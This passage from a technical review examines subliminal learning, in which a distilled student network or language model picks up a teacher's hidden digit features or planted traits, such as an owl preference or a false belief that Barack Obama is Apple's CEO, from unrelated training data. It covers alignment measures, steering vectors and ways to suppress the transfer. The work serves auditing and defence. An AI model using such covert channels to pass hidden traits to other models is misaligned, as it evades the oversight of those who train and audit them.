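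Cosine doesn't measure how far the student has moved, either. In the earlier three-number example, the teacher's change was (1, 0, 0) and the student's was (½, ½, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.71. A student whose change was half as large, (¼, ¼, 0), would have the same cosine. Dividing Δh_S · Δh_T by ‖Δh_T‖² gives the fraction of the teacher's change that the student has acquired, which is a half for the first student and a quarter for the second.

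This comparison of changes doesn't work for students whose hidden layer was re-drawn. The student and teacher start from different random layers, so their changes can point in different directions even if the student ends up with exactly the teacher's activations. For these students it's better to compare the final activations and subtract the score of the student's initial network.

There is good evidence that the direction of change matters, though it comes from weights rather than activations. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, used the standard digit networks with varying numbers of auxiliary logits. Before training each student, Madl computed the cosine between its first update to the hidden layers and the teacher's total weight change in those layers. This score, which Madl calls coverage, measures the fraction of the update that points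 in the teacher's direction. It predicted how well the student would later classify digits, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The size of the component in that direction was a poor predictor by itself.

The result fits the first-step derivation, in which the student's first update is approximately F · Δθ_T, with F the average of (A J)ᵀ(A J) over the noise images. If u is the teacher's weight change scaled to length 1, then

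coverage ≈ u · F u / ‖F u‖.

Madl found this approximation accurate to within one percent for teachers trained for one to ten passes. However, coverage is a forecast that depends on noise images and starting weights, not a measurement of the finished student. Weight changes with a small cosine could still produce similar activation changes on digits.

At each distillation step, Li and colleagues measured how far the student's class logits moved in the direction that lowers the digit-classification loss. This movement was noisy but consistently positive when the student and teacher started from the same weights, and stayed near zero when they started from different weights. None of these MNIST studies reports the cosine between activation changes on digits, although it could be computed in seconds from saved copies of the three networks. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) makes a similar comparison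 in language models, between a mean activation shift and a steering vector.

### A missing digit feature behind a large shared one

Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and CKA gives the large directions even more weight than their variance suggests. Take two networks with two hidden coordinates each. One coordinate is the same in both and has variance 10; it might be overall brightness. The other has variance 1 and is uncorrelated between the networks. In the teacher it carries the digit, and in the student it is noise. With these invented numbers, the covariance matrix of each network has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the covariance between them has 10 and 0. So

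CKA = 10² / (√(10² + 1²) · √(10² + 1²)) = 100/101 = 0.99.

The student contains no digit information at all, but its CKA with the teacher is almost perfect. Other measures reveal more of the difference.

| Measure in the two-coordinate example | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 |
| Cosine, pooled over all images | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Normalised Procrustes distance, d² | 2/11 = 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 2 |
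| Mean squared canonical correlation (CCA) | 0.50 |
| CKA on the digit coordinate only | 0 |

CCA detects the loss because it weights both coordinates equally. In a real layer, it also weights many tiny, noisy directions as heavily as the important ones. Kornblith and colleagues' argument for keeping scale is sensible when comparing networks as a whole. They also show that CKA can match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random weights, where other measures fail. But what this student learned about digits may account for only a small part of its layer's variation, and CKA is least sensitive to directions with little variation.

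The solution is to measure alignment inside the subspace that separates the digits.

1. On a set of fitting images, average the teacher's activations for each digit and subtract the overall average. The resulting ten vectors span at most nine dimensions.
2. Find nine perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace and put them in the columns of a 256-by-9 matrix U.
3. On test images, project the centred activations of the teacher, the student and the initial network onto those columns.
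4. Compute CKA or cosine from these nine numbers per image, and subtract the initial network's score from the student's.

Computing the cosine between the student's and teacher's activation changes in the same nine dimensions removes the effect of their shared starting weights and most of the variation unrelated to digits.

Even within this subspace, one digit can dominate the CKA score. Suppose that two networks both shift the 1s by 10 units relative to the other digits, and that 1s make up a tenth of the images. This shift has variance 0.1 · 0.9 · 10² = 9. If everything else the networks encode about digits has variance 1 and is uncorrelated between them, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99, although they agree only about the 1s. Brightness alone could cause the shift. Recomputing CKA with each digit left out in turn would show whether the score depends on any one of them.

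For networks whose units don't correspond, the teacher's U is an arbitrary set of directions in the student's layer. Finding a digit subspace in each network separately avoids this problem, but a high CKA score may then mean only that both networks separate the digits. If both map the ten digits to ten equally spaced points, their image-to-image tables are identical and CKA is 1, whether the second network learned from the first or was trained on labels. Smith and colleagues found much the same weakness in stitching.

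### A hidden label in small Transformers

*Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known comparison of global and subspace alignment in subliminal learning. It uses BERT-tiny, a small language model with 128 numbers in the layer studied, and artificial sentences of three words drawn from a ten-word vocabulary. Each sentence had a public label, which depended on whether the first two words were the same, and a private label, a pseudorandom yes-or-no value calculated from all three words.

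Okatan and colleagues trained the teacher on a public and a private label, then trained students only to match its outputs for the public one. They froze each student and fitted a linear probe for the private label. They calculated global CKA from all 128 activations. For subspace CKA, they fitted a classifier for the private label on the teacher's activations, took the single direction it used, and projected both networks' activations onto that direction.

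The table lists their results in order of probe accuracy. The paper reports leakage, defined as accuracy minus 50 points, but the numbers here are the accuracies themselves.

| Student's starting weights | Distillation sentences | Global CKA | Subspace CKA | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained teacher | same | 0.979 | 0.630 | 73.6% |
| Trained teacher | different | 0.975 | 0.608 | 71.8% |
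| New random weights | different | 0.974 | 0.248 | 70.0% |
| New random weights, another seed | same | 0.922 | 0.207 | 63.3% |
| New random weights | same | 0.845 | 0.241 | 62.0% |

Okatan and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on alignment in the direction of the private label, that global CKA is a misleading guide to it, and that shared starting weights are the decisive condition. The main comparison seems to support these conclusions. Compared with the student whose global CKA is 0.979, the student with 0.922 has a probe accuracy ten points lower and a subspace CKA of 0.207 rather than 0.630.

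The students with shared weights were copies of the *trained* teacher. Their hidden layers already contained the private label before distillation began, and since their public outputs already matched the teacher's, they had almost nothing to learn. A probe on the teacher scored 71.9%, about the same as probes on the copies. The experiment therefore tests whether a copy keeps a feature, while the digit experiment tests whether an untrained student acquires one.

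The probe results also lack a baseline from an untrained network. Okatan and colleagues describe the students with new weights as falling to chance, but the probe's accuracy was 62%, with a 95% interval from 59% to about 65%, well above the 50% expected by chance. These students might have learned something from the teacher, or a probe might reach 62% even on random layers, since there are only 1,000 possible sentences and the private label is a fixed function of the words. Probing the students before distillation would have distinguished these explanations.

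With a single direction, the subspace CKA score is the squared correlation between the two networks' projections, so 0.630 corresponds to a correlation of 0.79 and 0.241 to one of 0.49. The direction comes from the teacher's layer, and the same 128 coordinates don't have the same meaning in a student with new random weights. That student could therefore encode the private label perfectly along another direction without raising the score.

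The third row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with their conclusion. Its subspace CKA is almost the same as in the last row, but its probe accuracy is eight points higher. Global CKA, however, ranks all five students in the same order as probe accuracy. Okatan and colleagues reply that distillation on the public task can inflate global CKA even between networks with different seeds. That could explain the global CKA of 0.974, but not the 70% probe accuracy. With only five students, though, the matching order isn't strong evidence for global CKA either.

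They also tried to suppress the private label by penalising the student's activations along the teacher's direction. Subspace CKA fell from 0.630 to 0.541 and probe accuracy from 73.6% to 71.2%. The drop in accuracy is in the expected direction but small compared with the 95% interval for the original accuracy, about 70% to 77%.

Later experiments contradict the claim that shared starting weights are decisive. Brockers and colleagues' student models learned digits with re-drawn hidden layers, and Tang and colleagues found some transfer between language models that differed in initial weights, training data, size and architecture. The two-coordinate example still shows why global CKA can fail, and it is still worth comparing global CKA with a subspace score. For the digit student, this comparison would start teacher and student from the same *untrained* weights, use the nine-dimensional digit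 subspace, and include the initial network in every comparison.

### Noise images and digit images

The student is trained to match the teacher only on noise, so agreement on noise mainly shows that the training worked. The two networks can still disagree on digits.

The noise loss can barely penalise a weight error that matters a great deal for a particular digit. Suppose one hidden unit's weights in the student are 0.01 too high on 100 neighbouring pixels and 0.01 too low on another 100. If each pixel is uniform noise between 0 and 1, the errors mostly cancel, and the unit's input typically differs from the teacher's by about 0.04. For a digit whose stroke fully lights 80 pixels in the first patch and none in the second, the difference is 0.8, about 20 times larger.

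Studies should report alignment scores separately for noise and digits, subtracting the initial network's score from each. If alignment improves on noise but not on digits, the student has learned its training task without applying the teacher's features to handwriting. Improvement on digits is the evidence that the student has learned those features, and it's stronger if the improvement appears in the digit subspace.

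Mixing noise and digits in one CKA calculation would hide the difference. Noise images and digits probably produce very different average activations in both networks, and this contrast alone could push CKA close to 1. Skipping the centring step has a similar effect even when every image is noise. Any two images of uniform noise between 0 and 1 have a pixel cosine of about 0.75 because they have nearly the same average brightness, and much of that similarity carries over to the hidden layer.

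### Matching outputs does not guarantee matching layers

It may seem that a student whose outputs match its teacher's closely enough must also have a similar hidden layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this can be false. They study networks that compute the probability of output y as

p(y | x) = softmax of f(x) · g(y) over all outputs,

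where f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector and g(y) is the head's weight vector for y. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their activations and weight vectors span the whole hidden space, then their hidden layers are equal up to an invertible linear map. This earlier result is called linear identifiability.

Nielsen and colleagues show that two networks can have poorly aligned hidden activations when their output probabilities are very close but not identical. They start with a network whose activations form one cluster per class, each near that class's weight vector. They make a second network by rearranging the clusters and moving the weight vectors with them, so that a class may have different neighbours. Both networks choose the same class for every image, and their outputs differ only in the small probabilities given to the other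 classes. Lengthening the weight vectors makes both networks more confident, which shrinks these probabilities towards zero. In their simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the networks from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their hidden layers stayed at about 0.001.

Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers with a hidden layer of two units before the output. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. Their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The networks therefore performed about equally well with different hidden activations, but the divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical.

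The digit student's outputs constrain its hidden layer less than those of any of these networks. Linear identifiability requires at least one more output than hidden dimensions, so a layer of 256 units needs 257. The standard student matches only three, so most of its hidden layer would remain unconstrained even if it matched them exactly on every possible image.

However, the proof shows only that badly mismatched networks exist, not that training will find them. There is no obvious reason to expect a student that begins with the teacher's starting weights to rearrange its clusters, and the first-step derivation gives a reason to expect it to follow the teacher. The proof is more relevant to students with re-drawn layers. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar representations in experiments on artificial data with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units, so the problem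 may be less severe at realistic widths.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, offer a partial remedy. They prove that if the mean squared difference between two networks' logits is small enough, their hidden layers must be close to linear transformations of each other. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. If no output ever has a probability below τ, then

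squared logit distance ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) · divergence.

For τ = 0.1, the factor is 212, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a squared logit distance of about 2. In the image experiments, distilling by matching logits preserved more of the concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher than distilling with Kullback–Leibler divergence did.

This suggests that squared error is a better loss than Kullback–Leibler divergence for making the student's hidden layer resemble the teacher's. The 500-logit student of Brockers and colleagues had the advantages of a squared-error loss and more outputs than hidden dimensions. Even so, the guarantee covers only the images on which the logits match, which for this student were noise images.

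The choice of loss may matter less with few auxiliary logits. Li and colleagues found that their student's accuracy levelled off at about the same number of logits with either loss. They measured only the class head's accuracy, so the hidden layers produced by the two losses could still have differed in directions that don't affect the class head's output.

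## Testing whether the shared features cause the student's digit accuracy

A student's hidden layer can resemble its teacher's, and a probe can decode digits from it, even if the student makes little use of the shared features when it classifies. To show that these features affect accuracy, an experimenter has to intervene and compare the accuracy of the student's class head with and without the change. Several groups have intervened by changing how the student trains. Editing a trained student's activations would be a more direct test, but no one seems to have published such a test for this experiment.

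### Removing the helpful part of each update

Kitkana and Arora modified the student's training using two gradients at every step. One, g_distill, is the gradient of the distillation loss on noise. The other, g_digit, is the gradient of the digit loss, the cross-entropy of the student's class head on held-out labelled digits. When their inner product is positive, a small step that lowers the distillation loss also lowers the digit loss. The inner product was positive on most steps of ordinary training, although the gradients were nearly perpendicular.

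Whenever the inner product was positive, they replaced the distillation gradient with

g_new = g_distill − (g_distill · g_digit / ‖g_digit‖²) · g_digit,

which is perpendicular to g_digit. On all other steps they left g_distill alone. For example, if g_digit is (2, 0) and g_distill is (0.1, 1), the inner product is 0.2 and ‖g_digit‖² is 4. The formula subtracts 0.05 · (2, 0), or (0.1, 0), and leaves (0, 1). The idea comes from PCGrad, a method for training one network on several tasks, which removes this component when two tasks conflict. Kitkana and Arora removed it when the tasks agreed.

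With the projection, the student's mean digit accuracy over 100 seeds fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, with a standard deviation of 1.33 points. The distillation loss curves with and without the projection were visually indistinguishable. According to the paper's appendix, this is because a small step along g_new lowers the distillation loss by sin²φ times as much as a step along g_distill, where φ is the angle between g_distill and the gradient projected out. At the average cosine of 0.0075, sin²φ is about 0.9999. The projection therefore barely slows distillation, so poor distillation can't explain the drop in digit accuracy.

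This is strong evidence that the small aligned component causes the student's accuracy to rise. However, the intervention removes every first-order improvement in the digit loss but keeps the harmful component on steps where the gradients conflict. That probably helps explain why the digit loss rose markedly under the projection instead of staying at its starting value. Removing the component on every step would show how the student performs when its updates neither help nor harm digit classification to first order.

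The projection also isn't exact, because the Adam optimiser combines each gradient with a running average of earlier ones and rescales the result. The student's step can therefore have a component along g_digit even when g_new has none. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, showed in language models that this running average alone can carry a teacher's influence. Copying it from one training run into another did not immediately change the second network, but differences appeared and grew over later updates, which no longer used the teacher's data. In the digit experiment, this leakage seems more likely to weaken the projection than to explain a fall to 10%.

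### What a probe would add

Kitkana and Arora measured digit learning only through the class head, both when they chose what to remove and when they scored the student. The digit loss affects the hidden layer through the class head's ten rows of weights, so the projection blocks changes that would help this head but does not directly block digit information in directions the head ignores. They therefore did not test whether digits became easier to decode from the projected student's hidden layer.

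The projected student matches the teacher's three auxiliary logits on noise about as well as the normal student does. If the match also holds on digit images, its hidden layer still contains whatever digit information those logits carry, and a linear probe can recover it.

This test compares three networks with the same seed: the initial network, the normal student and the projected student. Suppose a probe scores 93% on the initial network and 95% on the normal student (invented numbers). If it also scores 95% on the projected student, the hidden layer still acquired digit information, and the projection only kept the class head from using it. A score of 93% would mean that the gain in probe accuracy also depended on the removed component. As with any probe on this student, the difference may show only with a few hundred labels or along the auxiliary head's rows. The teacher's class head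 would be less useful than a probe for this comparison. Its trained weights point in roughly the same directions as the student's initial class head, so the projection would probably block it as well.

### Weakening the alignment without removing it

Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed liminal training in 2025 to suppress subliminal learning in language models. It penalizes the student for moving away from the starting model early in training, when students acquire a trait fastest, then phases the penalty out. Kitkana and Arora adapted it to the digit student by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the initial network's auxiliary outputs and the student's. The penalty had its full weight for the first of the five passes through the noise, then declined linearly to zero.

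The penalty reduced the gradient alignment during the first pass, but the student still reached 48.97% accuracy. With 100 seeds in each condition, the 6.3-point drop has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it is real but small next to the 45 points that the projection removed. The digit loss fell more slowly at first and then faster as the penalty faded.

A rough calculation suggests why. At full weight, the penalty pulls the student's auxiliary logits towards the initial network's about as strongly as distillation pulls them towards the teacher's. For small differences, the student therefore settles roughly halfway between the two, reproducing about half of the teacher's shift in the same direction. It can make up the rest once the penalty is gone. Kitkana and Arora conclude that methods which only weaken the alignment may delay subliminal learning rather than prevent it. They tested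 one penalty strength and one schedule, so a penalty that stayed in place throughout training might do better, though it would also prevent the student from fully matching its teacher.

### Freezing parts of the student

Freezing experiments test where in the network the learning has to happen. Li and colleagues found that training only the hidden layer produced nearly all of the student's improvement. They don't report the spread across seeds, so the two-point gap between this student and the normal one could be due to chance.

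Training the hidden layer changes everything in it at once, so freezing the layer can't show which features matter. The network also had only one hidden layer. Freezing the first or the second hidden layer separately in the standard network would show whether the digit features can form in the last hidden layer alone, on top of random features in the layer below.

The bias-only experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* comes closer to testing a particular kind of change, a fixed shift in the student's activations. In the paper's account of language models, the student learns such a shift, and the experiment was meant to test whether this also explains the digit student. The student stayed near chance, and the paper leaves an explanation of the digit result to future work.

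A student that can train only its biases has just a few hundred parameters to adjust, so it may also fail to match the teacher's auxiliary logits, and its poor accuracy would then partly reflect that failure. A cleaner test, which needs no new training, is to average the activation change h_S(x) − h₀(x) over many digit images, add this average vector to the initial network's activations on every test image, and apply the class head. The resulting accuracy shows what the fixed part of the student's change achieves alone. Subtracting the same vector from the student's activations shows how well the student does without the fixed part.

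### Decodable digits that the class head cannot use

Xu describes an MNIST experiment that distinguishes between information that can be decoded and information that the network uses. The other MNIST papers report no linear probe, and this experiment partly fills that gap. During training, a matrix carries the output error back to the hidden layer and determines the direction in which the hidden activations should change. Xu rotated this matrix by an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The rotation changed only the directions in which the hidden layer learned, leaving the network's outputs, its loss and the size of the gradient the same.

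As the rotation angle increased, the fixed class head's accuracy declined overall, while a linear probe's accuracy stayed nearly flat. Xu then rotated the activations back using Procrustes alignment, fitted without labels, and the class head's accuracy recovered. Xu concludes that the rotated training encoded the same information in different coordinates.

The flat probe curve alone would be weak evidence that the shared features cause the student's digit accuracy. A probe can decode most digits from a network with random starting weights, so its accuracy could stay flat even if training added nothing. The recovery after Procrustes alignment is stronger evidence, because the class head is fixed and can't adapt to a rearranged layer. But the rotation is fitted to the activations of a network that separates digits well, so it may introduce some of that separation. Applying the same alignment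 to the initial network would show how much of the recovery comes from the fitted rotation.

Brockers and colleagues trained students with a re-drawn class head, which are a simpler case of the same distinction. Their accuracy is at chance even when their hidden layers are as good as a successful student's. Measuring the hidden layer alone cannot show which information a network uses, because that also depends on the class head.

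### Editing the finished student's activations

The remaining interventions change the student's activations after training, but not its weights. They are easier to interpret here than in most networks because only a linear map connects the last hidden layer to the class logits. An experimenter can save the activations once and compute the effect of any edit with a matrix multiplication.

1. Find the teacher's nine-dimensional digit subspace and the matrix U in the same way as for the alignment scores. Let P = U Uᵀ, which projects any activation vector onto this subspace.
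2. On the test images, save the activations of the initial network (h₀), the student (h_S) and the teacher (h_T).
3. Edit the activations in one of the ways below, apply the student's own class head, and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat the edit with other sets of nine directions as controls, then repeat everything with new seeds.

| Edit | New activations | What the accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | h_S − P(h_S − m) | whether the student needs anything in the digit subspace |
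| Undo | h_S − P(h_S − h₀) | whether it needs what distillation changed there |
| Insert | h₀ + P(h_S − h₀) | whether that change is enough without the rest |
| Borrow | h_S + P(h_T − h_S) | whether the class head could use the teacher's version |

In the first row, m is the student's average activation vector over digit images. Erasing towards m matters because ReLU activations are never negative, so m is far from zero. Setting the nine components to zero would also remove a constant contribution to each class logit, and the student might then give the same answer for every image even if it had lost no digit information.

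*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* replaces the student's component along one direction with the reference model's in its language-model experiments, because zeroing the component could produce activations unlike any the model normally encounters. This matters less when only a linear map follows. For the digit student, the undo edit is useful mainly because it reverses only what distillation added and keeps the digit differences already present in the random starting weights.

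The undo and insert edits are complementary. The activation change Δh = h_S − h₀ splits into two parts, and the change in the class logits splits exactly the same way:

C · Δh = C · PΔh + C · (Δh − PΔh).

Undoing removes the first part, and inserting keeps only that part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the initial network scores 10% and the student 55%, and that accuracy is 15% after undoing and 50% after inserting. The student's gain then comes mostly from changes inside the teacher's digit subspace. If accuracy were instead 50% after undoing and 15% after inserting, the gain would come mostly from changes outside the subspace, however well the two networks aligned inside it. If both scores were near 45%, either part would be nearly enough by itself, and if both were near 15%, the student would need both parts. The two parts' contributions to the logits add up exactly, but their effects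 on accuracy don't, because accuracy depends on which logit is largest.

Borrowing from the teacher needs more caution because the teacher's activations on a 4 already encode that the image is a 4, so this edit adds information that the student may never have had. A rise to 90% would show that the class head can use the teacher's digit directions, but not that the student relies on them. The edit is most useful as a ceiling for judging the student's own insert score. Inserting the teacher's change into the initial network, h₀ + P(h_T − h₀), gives the accuracy that a perfect copy within the subspace would reach.

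Another test swaps activation components between two images that the student classifies correctly, such as a 4 and a 9. It replaces the 4's component in the digit subspace with the 9's. If the class head then predicts 9 for most such pairs, the subspace controls the prediction. The replacement values are realistic in size because they come from the student rather than another network.

### Which nine directions to erase

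Defining the subspace by the teacher's digit averages makes the result informative, because a student that encodes digits along other directions would keep its accuracy. If the subspace were defined by the student's own averages, erasing it would give all ten digits the same average activations and hence the same average logits. A linear class head can rarely do much better than chance after that, so almost any student that classifies digits would lose its accuracy, whether or not it had anything in common with its teacher.

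Erasing the directions that the class head uses is equally uninformative. The head has ten rows, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predicted digit, so at most nine directions in the hidden layer can affect the prediction. Erasing them makes any network's head predict the same digit for every image.

The teacher's digit subspace also includes differences present before training. To focus on what the teacher learned, one can compute the ten averages from its activation change, h_T − h₀, instead of its activations. An effect of the undo edit would then point more specifically to features the teacher learned from digits and the student learned from the teacher.

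Erasing nine random directions is a weak control because it will probably leave accuracy almost unchanged. Random directions capture little of any activation vector and barely overlap with the directions that affect the class head. A stricter control erases nine directions that are perpendicular to the digit subspace and along which the student's activations vary strongly among images of the same digit. If this lowers accuracy just as much, the drop from erasing the digit subspace may come from removing so much variation rather than from removing digit features.

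### How erasure can mislead

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of test for language models in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting missing words. As a control, they erased an equal number of random directions. How well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much erasing it worsened the model's predictions.

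Their erasure method fits a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. A small example shows why one round isn't enough. Let a hidden layer have two units with activations

(s + n, n),

where s is +1 for one digit and −1 for another, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3. (The numbers are invented.) A probe can subtract the second unit from the first, which leaves s and gives 100% accuracy. Suppose the class head uses only the first unit. It is right about 63% of the time, because the noise often outweighs the digit signal.

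Erasing the probe's direction, (1, −1)/√2, changes both units to s/2 + n. The old probe can no longer decode the digit because its input is always zero, but the class head still scores about 57%. The erasure left half the signal in place, which an experimenter might miss and wrongly conclude that the head hardly used digit information. The probe's direction was the best one for decoding the digit, but the digit signal reached the class head along a different direction.

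Erasure can also make a direction seem more important than it is. Suppose instead that the class head subtracts the second unit from the first, as the probe did, and scores 100%. The second unit contains only noise, but erasing it lowers accuracy to 63% because the head uses it to cancel the noise in the first unit. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the erased direction encoded digits.

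Later methods reduce both problems by working from class averages instead of a probe's weights. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear classifiers are unable to achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activations. For ten digits, a single edit in at most nine directions is therefore enough. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. In the two-unit example, projecting out the direction between the averages would delete the first unit and leave (0, n). LEACE subtracts only s and leaves (n, n), which keeps the first unit's noise for anything that depended on it.

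LEACE would again remove nearly all accuracy from any student that classifies digits, because it uses the student's own averages. It is better suited to checking how much of a loss comes from removing other information along with the digit differences. If projection onto nine directions and LEACE remove the same digit differences but lower accuracy by different amounts, the extra loss comes from that other information.

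An existing class head can score above chance even when the averages are equal. Suppose a logit difference takes the values 1, 1 and −2 for images of one digit and −1, −1 and 2 for another. Both averages are zero, but a head that classifies by the sign is right two times out of three. A student that scores 20% after erasure may therefore be using the shape of the distributions rather than a digit difference that the erasure missed. Refitting a probe to the erased activations can help to distinguish these cases. If the erasure worked, the probe's accuracy should fall to about that of a constant guess, even if the class head's accuracy does not.

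## The same measurements in language models

In the owl experiment, the hidden trait is a preference, and the student trains on lists of numbers that its teacher wrote. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it has a vector of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The unembedding, an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the final vector into logits. The rows for numbers correspond to the digit network's auxiliary head and the rows for animals to its class head, but they all belong to one matrix that the model learned in pretraining.

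The digit probe has no direct equivalent for a trait such as a fondness for owls. A probe can try to predict digit labels from a single student's activations because the labels vary from image to image, but a fondness for owls is the same on every input, so a probe has nothing to predict. Okatan and colleagues could probe their small Transformers because the private label varied from sentence to sentence. Most studies instead compare the student's activations with those of its starting model.

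Researchers also usually make the teacher differently, by giving the starting model a system prompt, an instruction such as "You love owls" that comes before the conversation. The teacher's weights are then identical to the student's starting weights, so Δθ_T is zero and the first-step derivation doesn't apply as it stands. The prompt changes only the teacher's activations, and the question is whether the student's activations change in the same direction.

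### Comparing the student's shift with a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that induces a behaviour when it is added to a model's activations. At each chosen layer the edit is

h ← h + α · v,

where v is the vector and α its strength. One way to find v is to average the model's activations under a trait prompt and subtract their average under a neutral prompt. Another is to start with a vector near zero and adjust it by gradient descent until the model gives a chosen answer, such as "owl".

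To measure alignment, researchers run the student and its starting model on the same prompts p and average the difference at each layer ℓ:

shift(ℓ) = average over p of [h_student(p) − h_start(p)]

score(ℓ) = cos(shift(ℓ), v).

Averaging over prompts before taking the cosine can produce a high score even when movement along v is a small part of what fine-tuning did. As an invented example, suppose that fine-tuning moves each prompt's activations by 1 unit along v and by 5 units in an unrelated direction that differs from prompt to prompt. The cosine for a single prompt is 1/√26, or about 0.20. Over 100 prompts, the unrelated parts average out to a length of about 0.5, and the cosine rises to 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

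The shared part is worth measuring for a preference, since one fixed push towards "owl" can affect the answers to many questions. Looking for digit features means discarding the shared part, because it is the same for every image. This is probably why a fixed shift does not account for the digit student, although Blank and colleagues use one to explain transfer between language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

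### Teachers with a known steering vector

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt represented the teacher's trait as a vector, v, from the start. For each of four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they trained v to make the model produce a target, either one of nine animals or one of eight phrases such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They then added v to the model's activations while the model wrote number sequences, and fine-tuned students on 10,000 of those sequences. Steered teachers passed on their traits more reliably than prompted ones, which had a clear effect on only one of the four models.

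The students' activations shifted towards v. When Morgulis and Hewitt steered the teacher from a later layer onwards, the student's highest-scoring layer was also later. Subtracting v from the teacher's activations instead of adding it generally reversed the student's shift. The shift was about equally well aligned with v on questions about the trait, number prompts, and unrelated questions such as how to defrost a freezer.

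As an upper bound, they computed the same score for the steered teacher. Later layers process the added vector, so the teacher's shift is not parallel to v at every layer. A student's score of 0.4 is close to the bound at a layer where the teacher scores 0.5, but well below it where the teacher scores 1. The bound isn't strict, because a student's shift could in principle be more parallel to v than the teacher's. The digit experiment doesn't need this bound if the reference is the teacher's own activation change on the same images, because the teacher's score is then always 1.

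Morgulis and Hewitt also tried to recover v from the number sequences alone. They froze the starting model and trained a single new vector to make those sequences more probable. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new vector's cosine with v ranged from 0.155 to 0.968, depending on the trait. On Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines for the animal vectors were 0.45 to 0.60. The same procedure gave cosines near zero on numbers from an unsteered model. In preliminary tests, it failed on numbers from a teacher that was prompted rather than steered.

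### Prompted teachers

Blank and colleagues computed their vector by running the starting model on number prompts, once with a trait prompt and once with a neutral one, and averaging the difference in activations. As the student trained, its shift became steadily more aligned with this vector over the first 1,000 steps. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher stayed at a cosine of about 0.1. Random directions would have been too lenient a baseline, since two of them in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02 or less.

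A system prompt about any animal might shift activations in much the same way. To rule this out, they subtracted the average vector over all traits from the teachers' and students' vectors. Each student's vector still matched the teacher's vector for the same trait, while the cosines between different traits were mostly near zero. The digit version of this control would compare a student with teachers trained on different tasks.

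They also made edits similar to the insert and undo edits for the digit student. Adding the student's average shift to the starting model induced the trait, and replacing the student's component along that direction with the starting model's removed over half of the trait. When the teacher was fine-tuned to like cats instead of prompted to, adding the shift reproduced 58% of the student's preference, and removing it eliminated over 80%.

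Hadley and Gultepe (2026) reached a different conclusion about prompted teachers in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, which compared students of steered and prompted teachers on Google's Gemma 2B and on Llama 3.1 8B. To build a cat vector, for example, they recorded activations on the request "Tell me about cat" and subtracted the average over 55 animals. They steered one set of teachers with such vectors and prompted another set to love the animals. Each student trained on 30,000 number sequences.

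In the student of the cat-steered teacher, alignment peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had been steered. The student of the cat-prompted teacher acquired the preference at least as well, but it had no such peak at any layer, only a slight correlation near the output. Multiplying the steered students' average shift by the unembedding gave top tokens such as "Cats" and "owl", whereas the prompted students' top tokens were mostly unrelated to the trait.

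So a trait can transfer even when the student's shift doesn't align with the expected vector. The shift may still align with another vector, since the two studies defined their reference vectors differently. Blank and colleagues measured how the trait prompt changes activations on number prompts. Hadley and Gultepe measured how activations differ between questions about cats and questions about other animals, and an instruction to love cats may change activations quite differently. Comparing the shifts in Hadley and Gultepe's students with the shift the system prompt causes would show whether the choice of reference vector explains the disagreement.

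Another experiment by Hadley and Gultepe is harder to reconcile with a single shared direction. They froze the starting model and trained a steering vector on each set of numbers. The vectors trained on a steered teacher's numbers transferred the preference more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning did, but those trained on a prompted teacher's numbers failed to transfer it reliably. Morgulis and Hewitt saw the same failure with prompted data, but they also found that this kind of training can stall at low numerical precision, and a fainter signal from prompted data might be more vulnerable to this. The failures are therefore evidence, but not proof, that the prompt's effect is more complicated than one vector.

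A student can also align closely with a steering vector without acquiring a trait. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and with vectors for a few styles of speech. In every case the student's alignment with the vector exceeded 0.5 within 1,000 steps, but its behaviour changed only when the vector itself had a clear effect on behaviour. Across 16 animals, how strongly a vector could steer Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.75 with how strongly the student acquired the preference. An alignment score should therefore come with a test of what the vector does when added to the starting model.

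### One output matrix for the trait and the training data

Whether a shift in activations changes a model's favourite animal depends on the unembedding. If Δh is the shift in the final activations and w the row for "owl",

change in the owl logit = w · Δh.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the row for "owl" is (1, 0) and the row for "eagle" is (0.8, 0.6). If training raises the eagle logit by shifting the activations along the eagle row, by (0.8, 0.6), it also raises the owl logit, by 0.8. Removing the owl row's component along the eagle row leaves (0.36, −0.48), and the same shift then doesn't change the owl logit.

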